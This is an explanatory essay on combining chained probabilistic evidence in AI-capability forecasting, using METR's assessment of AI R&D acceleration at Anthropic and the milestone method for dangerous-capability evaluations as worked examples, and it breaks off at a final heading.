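# Combining chained probabilistic evidence when forecasting AI capabilities from indirect sources

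## Indirect evidence about AI capability and the probability it needs

A forecast of AI capability puts a probability on a statement such as "this model can finish a week-long software project unaided". Forecasters can seldom check such a statement directly, because the model is unreleased or the date is in the future. Instead, they infer it from evidence such as a test score or a newspaper story, and any step of that inference may be wrong. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement with a probability attached. A *link* is one step of inference to the next claim, and a *chain* is a run of links from an observation to the claim the forecaster cares about. Probability theory has exact rules for combining links and chains, but links and chains often depend on the same report, benchmark or assumption. One shared cause can make the probability from a single chain too low and the combined probability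 from several chains too high.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with internal data at Anthropic to find out whether Anthropic's Claude models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November without a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed this evidence on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster.

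The main evidence still public is a series of test scores. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). METR also held about fifteen interviews and saw figures on training compute (the processing used to train a model) and the results of informal Slack polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in these polls, users of the best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would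 be without AI.

Everything else is inference. METR first inferred from the scores that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It then inferred the cause, largely by elimination, and Rodriguez retraces this step in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the change. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. The timing fitted AI assistance, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, but most of the reasoning behind that number is redacted.

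Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, extends the chain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by estimating how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. She starts from the doubling and notes that capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If compute growth has not changed, algorithmic progress must have sped up by a factor of more than two, and she takes a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, output is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about 10, a figure she calls very uncertain. She observes that it agrees well with the staff's 12.

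The first step has drawn the most objections. Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that bigger runs tend to bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord argues, the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. METR's own checks are consistent with these estimates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers.

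The second step also has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the rate of improvement in OpenAI's scores also roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived (models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering). Nobody credited coding agents for that, since they were still too weak. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025, so perhaps the same training advance reached Anthropic later. The doubling could therefore be real but attributed to the wrong cause. METR grants that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but its claim is about what keeps the pace up now, which the public cannot check.

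In Rodriguez's account, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That may well be right, but outsiders then can't judge the main evidence directly. They have to judge how likely METR would be to reach this conclusion if it were false, given that METR says much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations.

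### What lies between a source and an ability

The Anthropic case draws on most of the kinds of indirect source that forecasters use. Each leaves a different gap to cross.

- Benchmark scores: between the score and the ability lies the difference between tasks that a machine can grade and work that arrives without clear instructions. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading-comprehension test while remaining useless for most tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar complaint about current models, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. The gap can run the other way as well, and METR warns that AECI has at times understated growth in real-world impact. Newer models have not made the job easier: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities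 are improving rapidly*, add in the rest of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".
- Trends: between a fitted line and a future ability lies the assumption that the line goes on, and often a conversion from one scale to another. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* turns a jump in index score between two Claude models into 2.86 doublings of "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Starting from 12 hours, that gives 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. No one in this calculation watched the model do two weeks of work.
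- Compute estimates: between the compute and the ability lies the efficiency of the training methods, which outsiders rarely know. A forecast from compute alone would have missed the acceleration that METR describes.
- Company statements: between the statement and the ability lie the company's definitions and its choice of what to publish. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2"; by Rodriguez's account METR got 1.97 from the private numbers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside knows what an earlier figure of 4 times meant or how the company surveyed its staff. Even a clear statistic needs more links. Kwa (2026) takes Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 and derives more than a doubling of researcher output, but only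 by assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.
- Press reports: between the story and the ability lie the original document and the reporter's selection from it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) both relay the doubling, and both got it from METR.
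- Expert judgement: between the expert's number and the ability lie the evidence the expert happens to have seen and the difficulty of turning it into a number. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, and now says that he was seriously wrong.

Self-reports, such as the staff polls, combine the weaknesses of company statements and expert judgement. METR (2026) says in its description of a survey of AI users that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, though surveys are cheap to run and can address questions that no other method can. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey in it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. The review also found that the company had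 counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

A conditional probability, written P(A | B) and read "the probability of A given B", is the share of cases with B in which A holds too:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Forecasters usually want to know the probability that a model is able given a high score. They usually know something about a different probability, that of a high score given that the model is able.

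Bayes' rule gets from one to the other, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.3 means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 3 to 7. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

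Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.3 to the claim that a new model can finish a week-long software project unaided. The model then passes a coding benchmark that 80% of models with this ability pass and 20% of models without it pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds go from 3/7 to 12/7 and the probability from 0.3 to 12/19, about 0.63. Counting models gives the same answer. Of 100 such models, 30 have the ability and 24 of those pass. Of the 70 without it, 14 pass. So 24 of the 38 models that pass have the ability.

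A striking number is therefore weak evidence for a claim when it would turn up almost as often if the claim were false. Infobae reports that METR treated the self-reported twelvefold gains as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's gain. In Bayes' rule, such evidence has a likelihood ratio near 1.

Suppose the model also passes a second benchmark, again with a ratio of 4. Multiplying gives odds of 48/7 and a probability of about 0.87. This is valid only if the two results are *conditionally independent* given the claim, which means that once you know whether the model is able, learning one result gives you no more information about the other. The results don't have to be independent overall, and normally they won't be, since able models tend to pass both. But suppose the two benchmarks share many questions. Among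 models that passed the first, perhaps 90% of the able ones and 60% of the others pass the second. The second result then has a ratio of only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the probability rises to 0.72 instead of 0.87.

### An evidence graph with five nodes

With more than a few claims it helps to draw them. An *evidence graph* shows claims and observations as points, called nodes, and links as arrows, called edges. The argument about Anthropic's researchers fits into five nodes:

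- A, an observation: AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.
- B, a claim: Anthropic's models are now gaining ability at about twice the old rate.
- C, a claim: AI's help with research accounts for most of that doubling.
- D, an observation: staff put their own speed-up at around 12 times.
- E, the claim of interest: AI multiplies the output of Anthropic's researchers several times over.

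One chain runs A → B → C → E, and the other is the single link D → E. The number on an arrow, its *edge probability*, is usually the probability of the next claim given the previous one. A 0.8 on the arrow from B to C would mean P(C | B) = 0.8. A full description of the link also needs the probability of C when B is false.

Dependence can arise in the first chain because the size of the Mythos training run bears on both A → B and B → C. If the run's size produced a one-off jump, there may be no lasting doubling, and AI assistance did not raise the scores. A forecaster may lower both probabilities for this reason. But the second probability should be conditional on B, and assuming B removes most of that doubt. Counting the doubt twice makes the forecaster's combined estimate too low.

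Dependence can also arise between the two chains, which meet at E. METR had already seen the polls and interviews when it judged B and C, and it described them as consistent with a doubling. Anyone who uses METR's confidence for the upper chain and then adds the polls through D → E counts some of the same testimony twice, and their estimate ends up too high. This makes the agreement that Cotra noticed between her 10 and the staff's 12 weaker evidence, though perhaps not by much if METR gave the polls as little weight as it said. A and D could also share a common cause, even if no one counted the polls twice. Models that had become very good at checkable coding tasks would raise the index and impress the staff, even if the rest of research moved no faster.

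### Measuring whether forecasts are any good

Forecasters are *calibrated* if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many settled claims, so one assessment like METR's is little evidence about METR's calibration, whether it proves right or wrong.

Two measures are common, and lower is better for both. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome, coded 1 for true and 0 for false. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. *Expected calibration error* is calculated by grouping forecasts of similar probability, then averaging the gaps between each group's average forecast and the share that came true, weighted by group size.

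Calibration error and the Brier score can rank forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose six of ten claims turn out true. A forecaster who gives every claim a probability of 0.6 has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, even though the forecasts do nothing to separate the true claims from the false ones. A second forecaster, who gives each true claim 0.9 and each false claim 0.2, is too cautious at both ends and has a calibration error of 0.14, but a better Brier score of 0.022. Most people would prefer the second forecaster. Calibration error also depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts, which matters a good deal when there are only a few dozen.

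## What multiplying along one chain computes

Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a chain gives the probability that every claim in the chain is true. Forecasters usually want the probability of the last claim alone, which can't be lower than this product and is often much higher, because the last claim can be true even when an earlier one is false.

Take a chain that starts from a newspaper story:

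- X0, the observation: a newspaper reports that a new model scored 80% on a coding benchmark.
- X1: the model did score 80% when its developer tested it.
- X2: it would do about as well on new problems of the same kind.
- X3: it can do similar work inside a large and messy codebase.
- X4: it can finish a week-long software project unaided.

### The branch where a middle claim is false

The chain rule follows from applying the definition of conditional probability over and over:

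P(X1 and X2 and X3 and X4 | X0) = P(X1 | X0) × P(X2 | X0, X1) × P(X3 | X0, X1, X2) × P(X4 | X0, X1, X2, X3)

The chain rule holds for any claims in any order, but the later factors are hard to judge because each is conditional on every earlier claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* shows how the factors simplify if each claim in a graph depends on earlier claims only through its parents, the claims with arrows pointing directly to it. In a single chain, every claim after the first has one parent, so the third factor reduces to the edge probability P(X3 | X2) and the fourth to the edge probability P(X4 | X3).

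Suppose that each claim has probability 0.8 if the previous claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The product over four links is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41. But the newspaper may have misquoted the score of a model that handles new problems perfectly well, and the product leaves that case out. The total-probability formula puts it back:

P(X2 | X0) = P(X2 | X1) × P(X1 | X0) + P(X2 | not X1) × P(not X1 | X0)

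With these numbers, it gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.70 for X2. Repeating the step gives 0.65 for X3 and 0.625 for X4. The difference between 0.625 and 0.41 is the probability that the model can finish the project even though at least one of the claims in between is false.

| Links | Product | Last claim, if X0 is true | Last claim, if X0 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
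| 3 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.6004 | 0.5994 |

Each link turns a probability p into 0.3 + 0.5p. A probability of 0.6 stays the same, and any other value moves halfway towards 0.6. After n links the probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ if X0 is true and 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ if X0 is false. The gap is 0.5ⁿ, which measures how much the starting evidence still matters. It is 0.06 after four links and 0.001 after ten, so by the tenth link the newspaper story has almost no bearing on the last claim. The product has by then dropped to 0.11, which looks like strong evidence against that claim.

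For other links, let a be the probability of the next claim if the previous one is true, and b its probability if the previous one is false. Each link multiplies the gap by a − b, and a long chain of identical links settles at b / (1 − a + b). The result depends heavily on b, which forecasters who only multiply never have to write down. Changing b from 0.3 to 0.05 lowers the fourth claim's probability to 0.45 and the long-run value to 0.2.

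The product is correct when b is zero at every link after the first, which happens when each claim requires the one before it. For example, the claims that a model can finish an hour-long project, a day-long project and a week-long project form such a chain if a model that can do a longer project can always do a shorter one. Most chains from a press report to an ability include a claim that could be true even if the one before it were false.

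### Two errors that make the number too low

Using unconditional probabilities for the links can cause a larger error than dropping the false branches. Suppose that before the story appeared, the forecaster gave each of the five statements a probability of 0.6, the one value that these links leave unchanged from one statement to the next. If the forecaster judges each claim on its own and multiplies, the answer is 0.6⁴ = 0.13. Using the proper conditional probabilities raises it to 0.41, the correct probability that all four claims are true. Adding the false branches raises it to 0.625, the correct probability of X4. A forecaster who adds the false branches but keeps the unconditional probabilities gets 0.6, the same probability they gave X4 before reading the story.

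In practice, a forecaster usually tries to condition on the earlier claims but doesn't revise enough. If three doubtful claims have turned out true, whatever made them true probably makes the fourth more likely too. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes the habit of splitting an event into stages, multiplying their probabilities, and trusting the small result. Its example is Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which gave each of six stages a 50% chance, for a product of 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, though a single outcome can't show that 1.6% was wrong. The better objection is that a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first believed, so 50% is too low for the fifth. The same objection applies to staged forecasts about AI.

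Leaving out the false branch matters less in that example. It is hard to win a nomination after failing at an early stage, so adding the other routes would not have changed the answer much. Which of the two errors matters more depends on the chain, and fixing one does not fix the other.

### Screening off

The calculation for X4 relied on an assumption. It used P(X2 | X1) where the chain rule has P(X2 | X0, X1), and it made the same simplification in the false branch. This is legitimate if X1 *screens off* X0 from X2, which means that X0 and X2 are conditionally independent given that X1 is true, and also given that it is false:

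P(X2 | X0, X1) = P(X2 | X1) and P(X2 | X0, not X1) = P(X2 | not X1)

Every later link needs the same property with respect to everything before it.

Roche, in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, gives an example where multiplying fails. A card is drawn at random from a full deck. If it is a heart, the probability that it is red is 1, and if it is red, the probability that it is a diamond is 1/2. Multiplying gives a probability of 1/2 that a heart is a diamond, but the correct probability is zero. The same error would occur if a developer trained its model on a benchmark's published questions and the model then scored 80%. The score is real, so X1 is true. A real 80% is good evidence that models in general can solve new problems, but it is poor evidence for this model, so the product is too high.

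Screening off can also fail in a way that makes the calculated probability too low. In another of Roche's cases, your daughter tells you that the neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. If she is wrong, she has probably mistaken another sports car for a Ferrari, so the car is still more likely than the average non-Ferrari to be a sports car. Similarly, a newspaper that gets a score wrong may have been writing about an unusually good model. The 0.3 in the false branch would then be too low for this chain, even if it is right for models in general.

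Roche also cites a result by the philosopher Mary Hesse that gives a condition under which the product is a lower bound. Suppose the starting evidence X does not make the next claim Z less probable once the middle claim Y is true, so P(Z | X, Y) is at least P(Z | Y). Then P(Z | X) is at least P(Y | X) × P(Z | Y), because Z is at least as probable as Y and Z together, and the chain rule gives the probability of both as P(Y | X) × P(Z | X, Y). So a shared cause that affects all the claims in the same direction, such as a model being generally strong, makes the product an underestimate. A cause that produces the evidence without the ability, such as leaked test questions, can make it an overestimate.

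### When support passes along a chain

Philosophers have mostly studied a more modest question. If X raises the probability of Y, and Y raises the probability of Z, does X raise the probability of Z? If it always did, probabilistic support would be *transitive*, as logical implication is. The example of the heart and the diamond shows that it isn't.

Hesse's condition does not guarantee that support passes along the chain. Learning that a card is red makes it more likely to be a heart, and a heart is certainly not a diamond. Yet learning that the card is red lowers the probability of "not a diamond" from 3/4 to 1/2, even though Hesse's condition holds and the product is a correct minimum.

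Screening off is enough to guarantee it. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, trace the result to Eells and Sober, who proved it for probabilistic causes in 1983, and to Tomoji Shogenji, who noted in 2003 that it holds for evidence too. They conjecture that Hans Reichenbach may have known it earlier still. The proof compares the total-probability formula with X and without it. Under screening off, the difference is:

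P(Z | X) − P(Z) = [P(Z | Y) − P(Z)] × [P(Y | X) − P(Y)] / [1 − P(Y)]

If X supports Y and Y supports Z, everything on the right side of the equation is positive, so X supports Z. In the newspaper chain, every claim starts at a probability of 0.6, and each link multiplies the gain over 0.6 by (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, which is the halving shown in the table.

The formula also explains why, under screening off, evidence *against* a claim does not carry along a chain, an oddity that *Transitivity and partial screening off* discusses. Two negative brackets multiply to a positive number. If an audit makes it less likely that a model had seen the test questions, and having seen them makes real ability less likely, then the audit makes real ability more likely.

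Roche's own contribution is a looser condition, which replaces the two equations with inequalities. X may then add some support for Z beyond what it gives through Y, whether Y is true or false, and support is still transitive. The looser condition covers the Ferrari example and probably many press reports.

But even when some support is guaranteed to get through the chain, it may be tiny. Roche and Shogenji prove in *Dwindling Confirmation* that, under screening off, each further link weakens the support that the first item gives, so long as no item in the chain logically entails its neighbour. Philosophers disagree about how to measure support, but the result holds for all thirteen of the main measures that Roche and Shogenji list. They connect it to the data-processing inequality in information theory, which states that no processing can make a signal carry more information about its source.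 They also cite counterexamples by Igor Douven, which show for three of the measures that support can meet any chosen threshold at each of two links and still fall below it across both. The book *Fading Foundations* (2017) applies the idea to the old puzzle of whether an endless chain of reasons can justify anything.

Roche and Shogenji distinguish dwindling support from dwindling probability, and forecasters should too. Suppose the newspaper story raises the probability of X1 from 0.6 to 0.8, and X2 has probability 0.95 if X1 is true and 0.9 if it is false. The probability of X2 given the story is 0.94, which is higher than that of X1, but it would have been 0.93 without the story. Anyone who presents the 0.94 as a finding from the newspaper is mostly reporting their own prior opinion.

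### A report seen through an uncertain middle claim

The likelihood ratio separates what the evidence adds from what the forecaster already believed. Lawyers have long had a practical interest in how it behaves along a chain. When a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene, the jury has to ask whether the defendant really was there and then how much being there bears on guilt. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, use the term *cascaded inference* for reasoning with one or more uncertain stages between what people can observe and what they want to know. They insist on distinguishing the testimony from the event, since a fallible witness might have given the same testimony if the event had never happened.

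Let C be the claim that a model can finish a week-long software project, B the claim that it passed a hard coding benchmark in a fair test, and E a newspaper report that it passed. Suppose that:

- P(B | C) = 0.9 and P(B | not C) = 0.3
- P(E | B) = 0.8 and P(E | not B) = 0.2

Assume as well that the report depends only on whether the model passed. Total probability then gives the probability of the report in each case:

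P(E | C) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(E | not C) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

The likelihood ratio of the report is 0.74 / 0.38 = 1.95. Treating the pass as certain gives 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 instead, and multiplying the ratios of the two links gives 3 × 4 = 12. A forecaster who starts at a probability of 0.3 reaches 0.45 with the correct ratio, 0.56 by treating the pass as certain, and 0.84 by multiplying the ratios. Multiplying likelihood ratios along a chain makes the evidence look far too strong, whereas multiplying probabilities usually makes the last claim look too unlikely.

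The ratio for the whole chain can't exceed the ratio for either link, so even a perfectly reliable newspaper couldn't have raised this chain's ratio above 3. Schum and Martin say that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. They add that under full conditional independence the position of the weak link doesn't matter, although many people feel that a weak first link must be worse than a weak last one.

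The strength of a report also depends on the size of the probabilities, not just their ratio. Suppose the benchmark is so hard that only 9% of able models pass, and 3% of the others. The ratio for the pass is still 3, but the ratio for the report falls to 1.17 because most reports of a pass are false. Schum and Martin find that a rare event weakens the evidence most when it is near the claim at the top of the chain. A reader can account for this by asking how often the source reports passes that didn't happen. In the original example, cutting the rate of false reports from 20% to 2% raises the ratio from 1.95 to 2.84, while making the newspaper report every real pass raises it only to 2.09.

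The assumption that the report depends only on the pass is also fragile. Suppose the newspaper prints whatever developers announce, and developers of weak models announce a pass 80% of the time, whether or not they got one. P(E | not C) rises to 0.8 and the ratio drops to 0.93. The report now counts slightly against the ability, even though a real pass still favours the ability and, for a forecaster who starts at 0.3, the report still makes a real pass slightly more likely. Schum and Martin make the same point about trials, where testimony can fail to favour guilt even when it favours presence at the scene and presence favours guilt.

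Middle claims often have more than two possible states. Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, give the general formula for a chain from data D through sets of possibilities B and A to hypotheses H:

P(D | H) = the sum, over every A and every B, of P(A | H) × P(B | A) × P(D | B)

The analyst carries the probability of the data under each possibility along this chain and applies the prior probabilities of the hypotheses only once, at the end. This avoids mixing prior opinion into every link.

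### How people reason through several stages

Johnson and Halpin worked for the US Army, which wanted to know how well intelligence analysts cope with such chains. In one of their experiments, 18 enlisted men judged which of three types an unidentified division belonged to, over 24 problems. Depending on the problem, they had information about the division itself, or knew only the type of one of its battalions or of one company within a battalion. The booklet supplied the probabilities linking each level to the next. The further the information was from the division, the more extreme the men's answers were relative to the correct ones, because they did not appreciate how much weaker a chain is than its separate links.

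One explanation is that people carry forward only the most likely middle claim, which psychologists call the best-guess strategy (Steiger and Gettys, 1972; Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973, *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*). Someone reasoning this way about the newspaper report would decide that the model probably passed, ignore the chance that it didn't, and use a ratio of 3. Like the product, this strategy drops the 0.2 branch in which the model didn't pass. But the product keeps the 0.8 as a factor, while the best guess rounds it up to 1, which leads to overconfidence in the conclusion.

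In Johnson's (1974) *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, soldiers saw two urns with opposite mixes of red and blue balls. An agent who sometimes lied reported what had come out of one of them, and the soldiers gave odds on which urn it was. Of the 21 whose answers Johnson analysed, 20 said they worked out the odds as if the report were true and then multiplied by the agent's reliability. Their answers correlated 0.80 on average with a rule of that kind and only 0.31 with the correct odds. Johnson points out that this differs from the best-guess strategy because the soldiers did discount for reliability. But they ignored the implication that if the agent had lied, a ball of the other colour had come out.

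The rule overstates the odds most when the evidence looks strongest. For example, one urn might hold 95 red balls and 5 blue, another the reverse, and an agent might tell the truth 60% of the time. If the agent reports a single red ball, the rule turns odds of 19 to 1 into 11.4 to 1. The correct odds are 0.59 / 0.41, or 1.4 to 1. With urns split 75 to 25, the rule gives 1.8 to 1, and the correct odds are 1.2 to 1. Johnson cites an earlier experiment by Schum, DuCharme and DePitts, who made the data unreliable by flashing it on a screen too briefly to see well. Their subjects also overrated the data, especially when it would have been stronger evidence if true.

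When the agent was fully reliable, the soldiers' odds were generally too cautious. This caution partly offset their mistake about reliability until the agent became quite unreliable. All these tasks were artificial, with every probability printed on the page, and Johnson wanted the findings checked in more realistic settings. The findings are only suggestive about forecasters who read company announcements.

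Aina and Schneider (2026) found a similar result in *Weighting Competing Models*. They gave people data that several processes could have produced, and the most common response was to put full weight on the process that fitted best. A forecaster would make the same mistake by deciding that AI assistance is the most likely cause of Anthropic's faster progress and then ignoring the other explanations.

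Splitting the problem into steps seems to help. Schum and Martin asked people to judge the small steps in a body of trial evidence, then combined the answers by formula. The results agreed more from person to person than when people weighed the evidence as a whole. Those whole judgements often differed even on which side the evidence favoured. In a similar study by Johnson and Halpin, intelligence officers read 50 messages about an enemy unit and estimated whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Officers whose computer did the multistage arithmetic gave the correct answer a higher probability, and did so sooner, than officers without help. But the experimenters had supplied the probabilities for the middle stages, so some of the improvement may have come from those numbers rather than the method.

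## Products of stage probabilities in AI evaluations and forecasts

Evaluators can test an AI agent on a whole task and on each of its stages, then compare the product of the stage probabilities with the measured success rate on the whole task. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2043 or 2070 this way, but some well-known forecasts also multiply stage probabilities, and the tests on agents suggest where this is likely to go wrong.

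### The milestone method

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how likely a model was to complete dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure. Complete successes were too rare to count. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 runs to show it, and a run can take hours. Their *milestone method* splits the task into stages that the agent must pass in a fixed order. Evaluators start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage, as if it had passed all the earlier ones, and multiply the results:

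P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × ... × P(Mn | Mn−1)

Multiplying the estimated stage probabilities gives a more precise estimate than counting complete successes. If an agent passes each of two milestones 5% of the time, only about five of 100 complete runs reach the second. Running each milestone 100 times takes roughly the same resources and cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 9.5.

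In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked whether the product is also accurate. They used ten tasks that involved running code, working at a terminal and solving logic or maths questions. GPT-4o, or the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on easier tasks, attempted each whole task and each milestone 100 times. Under strict grading, a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. The measured success rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on one of the ten tasks under strict grading, and on seven when only the final answer counted.

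All seven estimates were too low. On a task about quantities of freon, the method predicted a 56% success rate, but the agent got the final answer right in 91% of runs. Two of the seven errors were small enough to be noise, since a rate measured from 100 runs is uncertain by several percentage points. The other five are hard to explain as noise. The agent could reach the right answer without passing every milestone in order, and the product of the stage probabilities leaves those routes out, just as it leaves out the false branch in a chain of claims. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favours the method. The gap would probably be larger for a job like debugging a big codebase, where an agent can fix the bugs in almost any order.

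The single miss under strict grading had a different cause. Only seven of 100 attempts at that task passed the first milestone, all with poor work, and the agent did badly when it continued from there. Multiplying the stage probabilities gave 0.1%, but the measured rate was 1%. When the evaluators had the agent start the second milestone from a human-written solution to the first, the estimate rose to 4.3%. So the probability of passing the second milestone given the first depends heavily on how the agent, or a person, passed the first.

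DeepMind's team also had a fallback for estimating the probability of success when the agent never passed a milestone. At each step, an expert picks the first useful action from the model's ranked list of suggestions. If it is number i on the list, the step gets a probability of 1 / (i × (i + 1)), and the evaluators multiply these probabilities over all the steps. A step therefore halves the estimate even when the model's first suggestion is useful. One of the ten test tasks asked the agent to keep doubling a number through eight milestones. The agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the formula gave 0.4%, the result of eight halvings.

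The milestone product influences a safety decision most when the agent fails every run at every milestone. On a DeepMind task called "Implement paper", two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and Phuong's team reported an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the probability of success in an end-to-end attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) uses this record to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make while its probability of finishing the task stays below 1%. The record supports up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed. If each of the four milestones has the same small success probability p, B attempts give a risk of roughly B × p⁴ in the first case and B⁴ × p⁴ / 24 in the second.

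Both limits assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone during a real attempt than when evaluators started it there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example where this fails. A hidden condition holds with probability r, and every attempt in a campaign succeeds if the condition holds and fails if it doesn't. Evaluators who test two milestones in separate fresh runs will measure r for each and multiply to get r². But an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so the probability of passing both is r. If r is 0.01, the evaluators would estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000 when it is actually 1 in 100.

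The bound on risk from the DeepMind record depends heavily on this assumption. Forty failures in forty independent runs show, with 97.5% confidence, that the lowest of the four stage probabilities is at most about 0.088, because 0.912⁴⁰ is about 0.025. An agent can't complete all four stages more often than it passes the hardest one, so the risk per complete attempt is at most about 1 in 11, whatever the dependence between stages. If the stages are treated as independent, the same forty failures give a bound of 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 17,000.

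### One driver behind four stages

A less extreme hidden condition still has a large effect. Take a forecast with four stages, all of which depend on whether some trend in AI progress continues. The trend holds with probability 0.75. Each stage succeeds with probability 0.95 if it holds and 0.35 if it doesn't, and the stages are otherwise independent. Each stage on its own then has a probability of 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8, and multiplying four of these gives 0.41. The correct probability that all four succeed is:

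0.75 × 0.95⁴ + 0.25 × 0.35⁴ = 0.61

The two numbers differ because each success makes it more likely that the trend is holding, which makes the next success more likely too. Alternative routes don't explain the difference, since both numbers are probabilities that all four stages succeed.

| Stage | Probability, given all earlier successes | Probability that the trend holds, after this success |
|---|---|---|
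| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The middle column multiplies to 0.61, so the chain rule works if the forecaster conditions each stage's probability on success at all earlier stages. Conditioning only on the stage just before gives 0.8 × 0.88³, or about 0.55, which is too low because two or three successes are stronger evidence about the trend than one. The error from multiplying the separate probabilities grows with the number of stages. For ten stages of this kind, their product is 0.11 and the correct answer is 0.45.

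A driver that helps one stage and hurts another makes the product of the stage probabilities too high. For example, fast progress might make a technical stage more likely to succeed but also make governments more likely to step in, which hurts a political stage. If the technical stage has a probability of 0.9 under fast progress and 0.5 under slow progress, the political stage has the reverse, and fast and slow progress are equally likely, then each stage has an overall probability of 0.7. The product is 0.49, but the probability that both stages succeed is 0.45.

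### Success per step over long tasks

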